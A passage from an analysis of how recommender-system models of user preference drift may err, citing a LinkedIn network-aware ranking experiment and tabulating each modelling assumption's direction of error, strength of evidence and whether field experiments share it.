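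Platforms can fill some of these gaps by assigning connected groups of people to the same ranking. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) describes how LinkedIn did this to test a ranking designed to get creators more feedback from viewers. Creators became more active and more likely to stay on the site. A similar experiment that ran for a year and tested viewers' tastes with identical lists of items would fill several of these gaps at once.

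The table gives the usual direction of each error, with the exceptions that seem most likely to matter.

| Assumption | Direction of error | Strength of evidence | Shared by field experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users accept whatever they are shown | Too much drift, unless ignored items also change people | Strong for choices, weak for tastes | No |
| Users cannot leave | Too much drift | Strong that people leave, weak on how much this limits drift | No |
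| Users never tire of a topic | Too much drift, except perhaps for compulsive viewers | Strong for temporary boredom | No |
| Users get no information elsewhere | Too much drift, unless other sources push the same way | Moderate | No |
| Everyone has the same fast drift constant | Too much drift on average, too little for the most susceptible | Moderate for opinions, weak for tastes | No |
| Users have no friends or followed accounts | Too little drift, unless friends hold tastes steady | Strong for voting, weak for tastes | Usually |
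| Creators never adapt | Too little drift if the ranking rewards extreme content | Strong that creators respond, weak on the effect on tastes | Usually |
| The average describes everyone | Too little drift in a susceptible minority | Strong for unusual viewing, weak for susceptibility | Often |
| The catalogue is fixed | Either direction | Weak | Partly |
| A short period is enough | Too little drift if it is slow, too much if early changes fade | Moderate | Usually |
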